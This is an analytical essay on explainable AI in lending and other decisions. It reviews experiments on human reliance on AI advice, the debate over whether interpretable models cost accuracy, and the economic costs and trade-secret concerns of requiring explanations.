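The employee who used to decide on loans could give reasons for her decisions, but she may not have known what really influenced them. If the bank accepted her decisions anyway, it seems inconsistent to reject a more accurate system because it is opaque. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that such a double standard exists, and that it may arise because we overestimate how transparent people are. They review evidence that human decisions also lack transparency, and warn that some proposed rules would hold AI to a higher standard than is necessary or helpful.

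Zerilli and colleagues still want automated decisions to be explained, in the way people explain their decisions to one another. They describe this kind of explanation using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which we explain what people do by their beliefs and goals rather than by events in their brains. An explanation of a loan refusal should likewise mention that the system treats recent missed payments as a sign of future default, and leave out the network's architecture.

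People's explanations can also be useful when they are incomplete. Buijsman points out that others can judge the reasons someone gives, and suggests that people would not bother to explain themselves if it did not improve their decisions. If the employee says that she refused a loan because of the applicant's accent, her manager can overrule her, even if the accent was not her only motive. The comparison also leaves out scale, since a flaw in the system affects everyone who applies to the bank, while one employee's hidden bias affects only the applicants she sees. But the bank can also run an application through the system a thousand times with one detail changed, which it could not do with an employee. So the double-standard argument works against a demand for a full account of the system's internals, but not against a demand for reasons that a manager could check.

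### Does an accurate system lead to accurate decisions?

In the 2026 paper, Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, and treats the case for accuracy as an example of what John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. On this view a procedure is just if it leads to the right result often enough. Criminal trials sometimes convict innocent people, but defence lawyers, impartial judges and appeals help to keep such mistakes rare. Applied to AI, the argument is:

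1. A decision procedure is justified if it produces the right outcomes often enough.
2. A more accurate system makes fewer mistakes.
3. So a procedure that uses the more accurate system produces better outcomes.
4. So organisations should use the more accurate system, whether or not anyone can explain it.

Buijsman rejects the step from 2 to 3. In high-stakes settings, a person usually makes the final decision and may ignore the system's good advice or accept its bad advice.

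In support, Buijsman cites an experiment from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues, 2023), in which 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person classified 16 reviews, first alone and then again after seeing the system's verdict. The system was 86% accurate on reviews in general, but the researchers selected reviews so that it would be right about half the time, and they did not tell participants how accurate it was. Among those who received no explanations, accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it. Buijsman describes the system as 86% accurate and concludes that people failed to benefit from good advice. The experiment does not show this, because the advice they saw was wrong about half the time.

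How often people changed their answers is more informative. When they were wrong and the system was right, they switched to its answer 30% of the time. When they were right and the system was wrong, they switched 28% of the time. In other words, they kept their own answer about seven times in ten whoever was right, and could hardly distinguish good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues give a condition under which a person improves on the system's own performance:

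RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

IA is the number of cases in which the person starts with the right answer and the advice is wrong. RSR is the share of those cases in which the person keeps the right answer. CA is the number of cases in which the person starts with a wrong answer and the advice is right. RAIR is the share of those cases in which the person switches to the right answer. The condition requires people to correct the system's mistakes in more cases than they reject its right answers.

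Suppose the same people judged 100 ordinary reviews, the system judged 86 of them correctly, and its mistakes were unrelated to theirs. If they switched answers as often as they did in the experiment, they would correct five or six of its mistakes and reject about 27 of its right answers. They would end up about 64% accurate, better than the 55% they achieve alone but far below the system's 86%. This is only an illustration, because they might follow the system more often once they noticed how good it was, but it supports Buijsman's conclusion better than the original figures do.

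Other research suggests that a model's stated accuracy only slightly affects how often people agree with it. Buijsman reports a study by Yin and colleagues in which people who read that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those who read that it was 60% accurate agreed 75% of the time. People can also rely on AI too much. Klingbeil and colleagues found that participants in a financial game followed an AI's advice even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment.

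For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 applications each for a software job, judging applicants only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew each person's real maths score. Recruiters worked alone or with one of three assistants, knew how accurate their assistant was, and practised with feedback on the first 12 applications. The table shows results for the other 32. The recruiters' figures combine the average for those who worked alone with the estimated effect of each assistant.

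| Assistant | Assistant's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| Less accurate | about 75% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| More accurate | about 85% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 85% assistant scored about ten points lower than the assistant would have alone. They also did slightly worse than recruiters with the 75% assistant, the result that made the study well known. But when measured by the number of right and wrong decisions, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). It was borderline significant only on a score that also took the recruiters' confidence into account (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). Popular accounts have overstated the result. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters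 with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". Dell'Acqua's figures do not support the comparison with no AI, because recruiters with the 85% assistant did about as well as those without one, or slightly better.

Dell'Acqua explains the pattern with a model in which checking an application takes effort but always reveals the truth. Suppose a recruiter checks only when her chance of being wrong would otherwise exceed 20%. If her assistant leaves her with a 25% chance of error, she checks and gets the right answer. If a better assistant reduces that chance to 15%, she accepts its recommendation and is wrong 15% of the time. The data partly fit this model. Recruiters with the less accurate assistant spent ten seconds longer on each application, but they did not click on significantly more information. The assumption that checking always reveals the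 truth is far from realistic, because recruiters who worked alone were right only 72% of the time. Dell'Acqua says that a model with imperfect checking would have the same tension between the assistant's accuracy and the recruiter's effort.

Buijsman reports a similar problem in a study of 758 management consultants using the language model GPT-4. The model improved their performance on product innovation by 40%. But on a business problem for which the model lacked some of the context, consultants who used it did 23% worse than those who did not. Consultants who had received a short training in using it did 29% worse than the unaided group.

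Those who care only about accuracy can draw the opposite lesson. If involving recruiters lowers accuracy from 85% to 74%, they can argue that the employer should let the system decide alone. Buijsman expects that high-risk systems will rarely act alone, because rules such as the European Union's AI Act commonly require human oversight, but someone who believes that only accuracy matters would want to change those rules. A better reply is that the 85% figure depends on an unusually clear definition of a right decision, a maths score. Employers usually want several things from a new colleague and cannot look up the correct answer, so they cannot know that the system would do better alone.

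### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

Dell'Acqua's recruiters saw recommendations without reasons, so we cannot tell from their results whether reasons would have helped. Schemmer and colleagues tested this by also showing half of their participants the words in each review that had most influenced the system, highlighted with LIME, a widely used feature-attribution method. These people switched to right advice 39% of the time, compared with 30% in the other group, and to wrong advice 31% of the time, compared with 28%. Only the increase for right advice was statistically significant, and only barely. After the advice, accuracy rose by 2.5 points in the group that saw the highlighted words and fell by 1.6 in the other, but final accuracy did not differ significantly. Neither group met the researchers' own standard for appropriate reliance, which is that the person and the system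 together do better than either alone.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 4,589 participants (XAI stands for explainable AI). On average, people with both AI support and explanations performed better than people with no support, but explanations added little compared with AI support alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even the small average benefit may be an overestimate.

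Other experiments from 2026 help to show why the benefit is so small:

- In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the system's answer. After they had also seen an explanation, the figure was 48.8%. They knew that the system had been right about 76% of the time. Their confidence increased, but the explanations did not make them more accurate.
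- In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who read explanations by a large language model followed its predictions more often than people who saw only the predictions. Much of the increase came from cases in which the prediction was wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The most persuasive explanations also took people much longer to deal with.
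- *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a benefit. Explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when people received one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when the recommendation was broken down by type of input. But they did not help people tell right advice from wrong. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

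*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment with language models, which also found that explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. If this is all an explanation does, a bank could get the same effect by telling its staff to follow the system more often. Decisions would improve if the system is usually right and get worse if it is usually wrong, so these results give some support to the defenders of accuracy.

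Explanations can reduce people's reliance on a system. Buijsman describes an experiment by Spatola (2024) in which people solved reasoning puzzles with help from a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. People who saw only the answers relied on the chatbot more. When its answers became less accurate, they kept relying on it as much as before, and those who had relied on it most performed worst. A bank's system could also become less accurate if, for example, a recession changed who repays. Spatola's result suggests that explanations may be more valuable as protection when accuracy falls than as an aid when the system is working well. An experiment that kept accuracy constant would miss this benefit.

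### Which explanations can people check?

Buijsman writes that Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025) had more success. They designed explanations for a particular task so that people could easily check the system's answer, and found that overreliance fell and performance improved. Suppose the bank's system recommends a refusal because of a missed payment in March. The employee can check the account to see whether the payment was missed. If the system instead shows that payment history contributed 0.3 to the risk score, she has nothing to compare the number with.

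Work on language models also suggests that people do better when they can check an answer against something else. In the experiment summarised by *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, people relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. A more fluent model that makes fewer obvious slips would therefore give people fewer warnings. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who trusted a system more made more use of its explanations, while people who used the underlying evidence trusted it less. This is only a correlation, so the evidence may have made people sceptical, or sceptical people may have been more likely to look at it.

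General warnings are not enough. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also reports a 400-participant trial of three ways to discourage overreliance: showing a permanent disclaimer, highlighting words the model was uncertain about, and giving advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, and some participants became more confident after relying on the system inappropriately.

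Transparency about a system's performance is sometimes more useful than an attempt to explain its outputs. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-analysed an earlier experiment with hotel reviews by Lai and Tan. It measured separately how much performance people lost by relying on the system too much or too little overall, and how much they lost by failing to recognise when it was likely to do better than they were. The first loss was similar whether people saw heatmaps or a plain statement of the model's accuracy. But people who knew the accuracy were better at recognising when to follow the model, presumably because a heatmap doesn't show how often the advice is right.

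Comparisons between these studies are still rough. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found three different conceptions of reliance in recent research and clear gaps in what researchers measure. Also, many participants were online workers with little at stake, who might behave differently if they had to defend a refusal to a customer.

### Are the explanations at fault?

Buijsman does not take the disappointing results as evidence against explainability. In some of the studies, people who saw explanations were no better at predicting what the system would do with new cases. Most philosophical accounts hold that grasping an explanation improves prediction, so Buijsman infers that current methods fail to make systems understandable. If so, the experiments are weak evidence about the value of understanding, because the explanations did not produce it.

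This may be right about feature attributions, but it doesn't fit all of the evidence. People followed wrong predictions more often after reading the language models' explanations, so these explanations seem to have persuaded people without informing them. The claim also becomes impossible to test if we count every explanation that fails to improve decisions as one that people didn't understand, because no experiment could then show that understanding is unhelpful.

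*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) describes understanding as a set of abilities that researchers can measure: recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. An experiment could first measure whether an explanation helps people predict or assess a system's outputs, and then whether the people it helped made better decisions. If they predicted the system better but relied on it no more wisely, poor explanations would not be the only cause.

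That outcome is quite possible, because someone can predict what a system will do without knowing when it is wrong. An employee who learns that the bank's system refuses everyone with debts above a certain level can predict its refusals perfectly, but she still won't know whether a particular applicant would have repaid. To know when to override the system, she needs information about the applicant or about the system's past mistakes. It is therefore reasonable to expect explanations to improve her decisions only when they help her find that information.

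### Correcting mistakes afterwards

Buijsman's other argument from outcomes is that a system's accuracy when it goes into use does not show how well an organisation will find and correct its mistakes after a decision. How well it does so could make a large difference over the years.

Some corrections need only transparency. If the bank has recorded someone else's debts under the applicant's name, she can have the record corrected once she sees the data. But suppose the record is right and she missed two payments while she was in hospital. To argue that the missed payments should not count against her, she has to know that they did. Buijsman thinks there is no good alternative to explainability when the objection is to the reasoning and not the facts.

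Henin and Le Métayer have proposed a procedure that might provide one. A person who disagrees with a decision suggests a different rule, and the system's defenders must show that the existing rule is better overall. Buijsman replies that nobody knows exactly where an opaque system draws the line between approval and refusal, so it is hard to say how the proposed rule differs. Even if an alternative system gave the applicant the loan, the bank would not know whether that system had corrected a mistake or merely produced a different result.

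Engineers face a similar problem when they try to prevent a mistake from recurring. They can diagnose some faults from the outputs alone. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, for example, the similar shape and colour made the reason fairly obvious. Subtler errors are harder to diagnose, and explanations might allow engineers to fix them more precisely. Buijsman admits that this may be partly wishful thinking, because engineers can often change a system only by retraining it on different data. Techniques that identify and alter particular parts of a neural network are promising, but the changes can have unintended effects elsewhere.

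This argument has less experimental support than the one about reliance. Buijsman cites no trial that compares how quickly organisations correct mistakes with and without explanations. The argument is more plausible for individual complaints, where the applicant needs to know what to dispute, than for engineering, where records of errors may be just as useful.

Buijsman also accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, outcomes alone give no reason to replace it with a less accurate but explainable procedure. Whether explainable systems are less accurate is a separate question. When staff would otherwise have to accept or reject an opaque system's verdict, Buijsman would prefer to give the system a different role.

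## Does making a system explainable make it less accurate?

Adding a post-hoc explanation to a model doesn't make it less accurate, because its predictions stay the same. The supposed trade-off between explainability and accuracy applies only if the bank makes its system explainable by restricting itself to interpretable models.

### Stating the trade-off

Let F be the set of all models the bank could train, I the smaller set of those a person could follow, and R(f) the error of a model f on future applicants. The cost of interpretability is then:

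cost = (lowest R(f) for any f in I) − (lowest R(f) for any f in F)

This loss of accuracy cannot be negative, because every model in I also belongs to F, and the best model in a family is always at least as good as the best in any smaller family it contains. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a similar nesting among interpretable models, in which scoring systems, such as the bank's table of points, are a kind of linear model, and linear models are a kind of additive model.

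In practice, the bank doesn't know which model is best in either set, so it chooses one that fits its limited records well. A very flexible model may fit chance patterns in those records and then do worse on new applicants, which is called overfitting. In 2020 Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy analysed this mathematically by treating interpretability as a restriction on which models can be chosen. The restriction lowers accuracy if it excludes all the good models, but it can raise accuracy if some remain, because it makes overfitting less likely. Buijsman lists their paper among empirical studies that found no clear inverse relation between accuracy and explainability, but it is a theoretical analysis of when a trade-off would appear.

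### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known critic of the supposed trade-off. Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, calls it "a myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Part of the argument relies on the Rashomon set, which contains every model that is almost as good as the best one:

Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

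L(f) is the model's loss, a measure of its error on the data. f* is the model with the lowest loss, and ε is a small margin that the bank is willing to give up. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The argument is roughly:

1. On many problems, a large and varied set of models is within ε of the best.
2. A large and varied set is likely to contain an interpretable model.
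3. So there is probably an interpretable model that is nearly as accurate as the best one.
4. So an organisation that makes high-stakes decisions should look for it before it settles for an opaque model.

Premise 1 is plausible for tabular data, which consists of rows of named features such as income, debts and missed payments. People chose these features because they mean something, and many of them affect the risk of default in a fairly simple way. The outcome also depends on events that application forms don't record, such as a later illness or redundancy. These events limit how accurate any model can be, and quite different models can get close to that limit. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones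 on a well-known collection of datasets.

Premise 2 is weaker, because a Rashomon set could be enormous and still contain only slight variations on one complicated network. Even if a simple model exists, it can be hard to find. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that searches for the best small decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. Its trees were smaller than the standard method's and about as accurate, but training took roughly a hundred times as long.

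The argument also depends on the size of the margin ε. If the bank processes 100,000 applications a year, a margin of one percentage point means 1,000 more mistakes. Rudin denies only that a trade-off is necessary, so a bank that finds one in its own data has not refuted the argument. But the bank should have tried to build an interpretable model first, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) complains that most people who use machine learning don't try.

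### How an additive model keeps its effects visible

A generalised additive model (GAM) is much more flexible than a table of points, but it still keeps the effect of each feature separate. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, gives the general form as:

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Each x is a feature, such as the applicant's debts. Each f is a curve, learned in training, that converts that feature's value into a score. β₀ is a starting score that is the same for everyone. The link function g relates the prediction y to the total score. When y is a probability, the total score is usually the logarithm of the odds.

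Suppose the applicant's score starts at −2.0. Her debts add 0.9, her missed payments add 0.6, and her income subtracts 0.4. The total is −0.9, which corresponds to a 29% risk of default. If her debts had added nothing, her risk would have been 14%. The model adds up these numbers to make its prediction, whereas a feature attribution for an opaque model comes from a separate method. Staff can also look at the full debt curve to see how the model would treat other applicants. In the pneumonia case, a curve like this would have shown the researchers that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death.

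An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that builds its curves from decision trees. Training fits a very small tree to one feature, which slightly reduces the remaining error, then does the same for each other feature in turn, and repeats this cycle many times. The trees for each feature add up to a single curve, so the finished model has one graph per feature. Amsterdam chose an EBM for its trial of a system to screen welfare applications.

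A GAM of this kind cannot represent an effect that depends on another feature. For example, eight in the morning is a busy time for hiring bikes on a working day but not on a Sunday. Designers can add terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), each covering two features, which can be drawn as coloured maps. On a bike-hire dataset, Koike found that these terms cut an EBM's typical error from 99.8 to 49.4, compared with 40.6 for the better of two opaque models. On Californian house prices, they cut the EBM's error from 0.550 to 0.462, slightly below the better opaque model's 0.469.

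### What do benchmark comparisons find?

Several studies have supported Rudin. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven GAMs with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. It found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability after 68,500 runs to tune the models. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, and EBMs did best overall. They included no opaque models, so a bank could use their results to choose an interpretable model but not to estimate how much accuracy it would give up.

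The opaque models have since improved. For years the standard choice for tabular data was boosted trees, such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. These also add up many small decision trees, but each tree can combine several features, so the model doesn't reduce to one graph per feature. The newer competitors are tabular foundation models, neural networks trained in advance to make predictions from tables in general. The bank could give such a network its past applications as examples and have it assess a new applicant without further training.

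*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compared all these types on four collections of classification datasets. The table shows the average percentage of correct predictions. TabICLv2 is a tabular foundation model, and TICL³ is the paper's own method.

| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
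|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |
| EBM | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| XGBoost | 84.2 | 86.3 | 79.4 | 81.6 |
| CatBoost | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| TICL³ | 85.6 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| TabICLv2 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |

The EBM was within a point of CatBoost on three collections and two points behind on the other. It trailed TabICLv2 on all four, by 1.4 to 5.1 points. Logistic regression, a simple linear model, did much worse than the EBM, so a bank that gives up on interpretable models after trying only a linear one may be overestimating how much accuracy they sacrifice. Eisenberg and colleagues limited each training set to 1,600 rows. A large bank has far more records, and the gaps might be different there.

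The TabArena benchmark shows a bigger difference. It rates models with the Elo system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead corresponds to ten wins for every loss (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). *TabAbax* (2026) gives ratings for 99 model configurations on 51 datasets. The tuned linear model scored 949, the tuned EBM 1,220, tuned XGBoost 1,336, and the top foundation model, Kumo-Tabular, 1,957. These ratings imply that XGBoost would beat the EBM on about two datasets in three, and that Kumo-Tabular would beat the EBM on nearly all of them.

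Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins, not by how much, so they can make small differences look large. TabArena also reports that the best method on each dataset had, on average, an error 21% lower than the EBM's, 18% lower than XGBoost's and 4% lower than Kumo-Tabular's. These percentages are relative, so a 21% reduction would take an error of 0.10 to about 0.08.

The gap is wider for regression, which means predicting an amount, such as how much a borrower will fail to repay. Judging by the ratings, tuned XGBoost would beat the tuned EBM about 86% of the time on TabArena's 13 regression datasets, compared with 60% on the classification datasets. Eisenberg and colleagues also found that EBMs had a higher average error across 119 regression datasets, at 0.601, compared with 0.537 for CatBoost and 0.479 for TabICLv2.

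A bank that replaced boosted trees with an EBM for approving or refusing loans would probably lose little accuracy, and perhaps none. It should now expect some loss compared with the best foundation models. Kruschel and colleagues found no strict trade-off, but they ran their tests before today's leading foundation models appeared, so their finding is no longer enough to show that none exists. These results are also averages, and datasets differ widely, so the bank can find out how much accuracy it would lose only by training both kinds of model on its own records.

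### Can the gap be closed?

Some researchers are trying to make foundation models themselves more interpretable. To assess an applicant, TICL³ uses a foundation model to find up to 400 similar past cases. It then combines a linear model fitted to all the data with a linear correction fitted to those cases, giving a set of weights for this applicant that produce her score directly. TICL³ came within 0.3 to 1.6 points of TabICLv2.

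In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) instead make each prediction a weighted average of past outcomes, so the bank could see which earlier borrowers counted most. They report that their method, KernelICL, performed on par with existing foundation models on 55 datasets. Eisenberg and colleagues found a larger gap, with the better-performing version of KernelICL scoring between 0.5 and 4.6 points below TabICLv2.

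Both methods leave an important step opaque. The applicant could check the final sum, but nobody could tell her why the network treated those borrowers as similar to her. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a feature with a weight of zero may still have influenced which cases the network selected. The weights also change from one applicant to the next, so the bank could not publish them as a general rule. These methods may be useful for explaining single decisions, but they are not interpretable in the way a table of points is, so their high accuracy doesn't show that fully interpretable models are now as accurate as opaque ones.

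### Images, speech and free text

The gap is much larger for images, speech and free text, because the raw inputs have no fixed meaning. "Missed payments" means the same thing in every row of the bank's data, but the pixel in the top left corner of a photograph may show sky in one picture and a face in another. If the photographer moves the camera slightly, almost every pixel changes although the subject is the same. Fitting a separate curve to each pixel is therefore of little use. Even for handwritten digits, which are small and neatly centred, a linear model of the pixels gets about 92% right, while neural networks get over 99%.

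Neural networks do better because they learn their own features in many layers, combining pixels into edges, edges into shapes and shapes into objects. Speech and text raise the same problem, since the meaning of a sound or word depends on what surrounds it. Language models take feature learning furthest. Nobody names a network's features in advance, and many match no concept that people use.

Rudin nevertheless includes computer vision among the fields in which interpretable models could replace opaque ones. Some image classifiers compare parts of a picture with parts of stored examples, so a user can see that the system identified a bird because its beak resembled one in a stored example. A neural network still determines what counts as a resemblance. Another option is to have a network measure the size and shape of a tumour in a scan and a GAM estimate the risk from those measurements.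 Doctors could then check the measurements against the scan and follow the rest of the calculation, but the estimate would not reflect any useful information in the scan that the measurements leave out.

### Do people understand interpretable models?

Most of these comparisons measure accuracy carefully but barely measure interpretability. Billa and colleagues use structural measures, such as the number of terms in an equation or nodes in a tree, and accept that these don't allow a fair comparison between different kinds of model. The measures also don't show whether anyone understands the result.

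EBMs illustrate the problem. Koike argues that their curves are often so irregular that people cannot check them against what they know about the subject. There can also be too many of them. The bike-hire data has 13 features, and the usual settings allow an EBM to add five pairs per feature, which could mean 78 graphs. Koike's alternative, BAM, uses 15 graphs, each showing a single smooth peak or valley. The bike-hire results suggest a trade-off within interpretable models, between accuracy and the amount people have to read:

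| Model | Graphs to inspect | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| EBM without pairs | 13 | 99.8 |
| BAM | 15 | 66.0 |
| EBM with pairs | up to 78 | 49.4 |
| Better of the two opaque models | – | 40.6 |

*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (John, 2025) points out a deeper problem: different sets of curves can give the same predictions. If people with high incomes nearly always have large mortgages, training could attribute much of the effect of income to the mortgage instead, and the predictions would hardly change. The bank could then truthfully tell the applicant that her mortgage counted against her, although in an equally accurate model it would have been her income. The same problem arises with the Rashomon set. A larger set makes it easier to find a simple model, but gives less reason to treat that model's explanation as the only correct one.

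Studies of users also cast doubt on the usual ranking of models. In *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!*, Wanner and colleagues (2021) studied how people perceived five common algorithms on four datasets, with both low and high stakes. They found that the relationship between accuracy and explainability depended on the situation and was much less gradual than in textbook diagrams, which often show explainability falling steadily as accuracy rises. In later work from the same group, Herm found that the algorithms fell into three levels of explainability. If that is right, a designer could choose the most accurate algorithm within a level without making the system seem harder to understand.

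People may feel that they understand a model when they don't, so their perceptions are only part of the evidence. Bell and colleagues (2022) tested understanding more directly in two areas of public policy, including whether people could predict a model's output and identify its most important feature. They found that opaque models could be as explainable to people as supposedly interpretable ones, partly because extra information about a model sometimes confused people.

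The two kinds of model still differ, despite these results. Given a week, an auditor can work through all 78 graphs of an EBM and find a curve that treats older applicants unfairly, even if most of the bank's staff couldn't follow more than the first ten. If the bank wants staff or applicants to understand the model, it would need to test whether they can predict and question its decisions. If they can't, the bank may have given up accuracy without making the decisions any easier for them to understand.

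## How is transparency weighed against cost, secrecy and profit?

Even if the bank can find an interpretable model that is as accurate as an opaque one, someone still has to design the explanations, store the records behind them and deal with applicants who write back. The information disclosed may also help competitors or fraudsters. Beaudouin and colleagues list seven kinds of cost. The table shows how each could arise at the bank and who would mainly bear it.

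| Cost | How it could arise | Who mainly bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers build a separate explanation function for each kind of decision | The bank |
| Lower accuracy | The bank gives up a better model because nobody can explain it | The bank and the people it misjudges |
| Audit logs | The bank stores a record of every decision | The bank and the people in the records |
| Trade secrets | Competitors learn how the model works | The bank |
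| Conflict with security and other policies | Fraudsters learn what the system looks for | The bank and its honest customers |
| Less flexibility | A reason given once commits the bank to the same rule next time | The bank |
| Slower innovation | Work on explanations delays new products | The bank and future customers |

Some of these drawbacks are larger than they look. Engineers have proposed a recorder for self-driving cars, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, but it could hold only the last three hours of driving. Banks have cited explainability as one reason for not adopting better systems to detect money laundering, although the authorities seize less than 1% of criminal transfers.

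The loss of flexibility is more debatable. If the bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of two missed payments, the next person with two missed payments can expect the same answer. Beaudouin and colleagues count this as a cost because the next case may not justify the same rule, but for applicants the consistency is a benefit.

Beaudouin and colleagues hold that explanations are socially useful only if their total benefits exceed their total costs. The best explanation is the one with the largest net benefit:

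net benefit = total social benefits − total social costs

An explanation can have a positive net benefit without being the best one available. Suppose a short letter costs £2 and gives £5 of benefit, while a long report costs £8 and gives £9. Both are worth having, but the letter is better because its net benefit is £3 and the report's is only £1.

The benefits generally grow with the harm a system can do, so under the rule a fatal accident justifies a detailed explanation but a recommendation for a television series does not. Many of the benefits have no price, so Beaudouin and colleagues suggest scoring each cost and benefit, for instance as low, medium or high. Scoring makes the bank write down considerations it might otherwise ignore, but it can't settle close cases, because nobody knows whether two medium costs outweigh one high benefit.

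### Would the bank explain enough if left alone?

The rule includes everyone's costs and benefits, but a bank that cares only about profit considers only its own. Suppose an explanation costs the bank £6, saves it £2 in telephone calls, and is worth £10 to an applicant who was refused a loan, because she can correct her record or apply elsewhere with a better chance. Society would gain £6, but the bank would lose £4, so it doesn't give the explanation. It can't recover the loss by charging her more for the loan, because she doesn't get one.

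The bank may also overestimate how much disclosure costs society. If a rival copies its model, the bank counts all of its lost profit as a cost, although some of that money goes to the rival or to borrowers who get cheaper loans. Copying harms society mainly if it discourages banks from developing good models.

A profit-seeking bank may explain too little, and it may also give the wrong kind of explanation. It gains from explanations that reassure people and reduce complaints, but it may lose from explanations that help them win appeals.

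Competition could correct some of this if customers chose their bank partly for its explanations. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, modelled two firms that compete on quality, price and explanations. A customer's benefit from firm i is:

uᵢ = V + θqᵢ − pᵢ − t(1 − ξᵢ)|x − eᵢ|

V is the product's basic value to the customer, q is its quality, θ is how much the customer cares about quality, and p is the price. ξ is the level of explanation, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). |x − e| is the distance between the kind of explanation the firm gives and the kind that suits this customer, and t is how much customers mind the mismatch. The model's assumptions are that explanations cost nothing to produce, don't affect quality, and don't help cheats or copycats.

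Firms in the model may still give less than a full explanation. If they explain in different ways, each attracts the customers its explanations suit and can charge them more. As both firms approach full explanation, customers become equally happy with either method, so the firms have to compete on price. When customers choose mainly by explanation and the firms use different methods, unregulated firms set the level of explanation at ξ = 1 − 1/(36βt), where 1 is full explanation, β reflects the cost of quality and t reflects how much customers care about explanations. This level is always below 1 but gets closer to it as t rises.

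Mohammadi and colleagues found that requiring explanations generally leaves society at least as well off as making them optional. But a requirement to explain everything can make both firms unprofitable, so they leave the market and customers are worse off too. The paper is therefore a better argument against requiring full explanations than against regulation in general.

The model also leaves out most of the moral case for transparency. Explanations have value in it only because customers like them, not because they correct errors or expose discrimination. Every customer in the model buys from one of the two firms, which excludes applicants who leave without a loan, even though the paper uses rejected loans as an example.

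*Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025) estimates what a right to explanation would cost a real retailer of durable goods that sends some customers $10 discounts. If the retailer had to choose who gets a discount by a method its staff could explain, its profit would fall by 23 cents per customer. The estimate leaves out any benefit to customers, which is probably small when only a discount is at stake. It is therefore a poor guide to lending, where both the costs and the benefits could be much larger.

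### Trade secrets

Publishing a model reveals any trade secrets it contains. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a car insurer whose competitors could use its pricing model without having paid to develop it. A competitor might also copy a model without seeing it, by submitting many invented applications and training its own model on the answers. Detailed explanations would make this easier because each answer would reveal more.

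Mohammadi and colleagues accept that such copying may be possible, but they knew of no research showing that a firm had lost secrets in practice by providing explanations. This is weak evidence that the danger is small, since a firm that loses a secret has little reason to publicise the loss.

The risk also depends on what the bank discloses. Beaudouin and colleagues point out that source code often adds little to an explanation, particularly for machine learning, so a duty to publish it could destroy a secret without helping applicants. They also warn that too much disclosure could hurt small competitors more than large ones. A letter giving the main reasons for a refusal reveals much less than source code. Accident investigators may need the code, but they can examine it in confidence. Courts decide how far trade secrecy limits a legal duty to explain.

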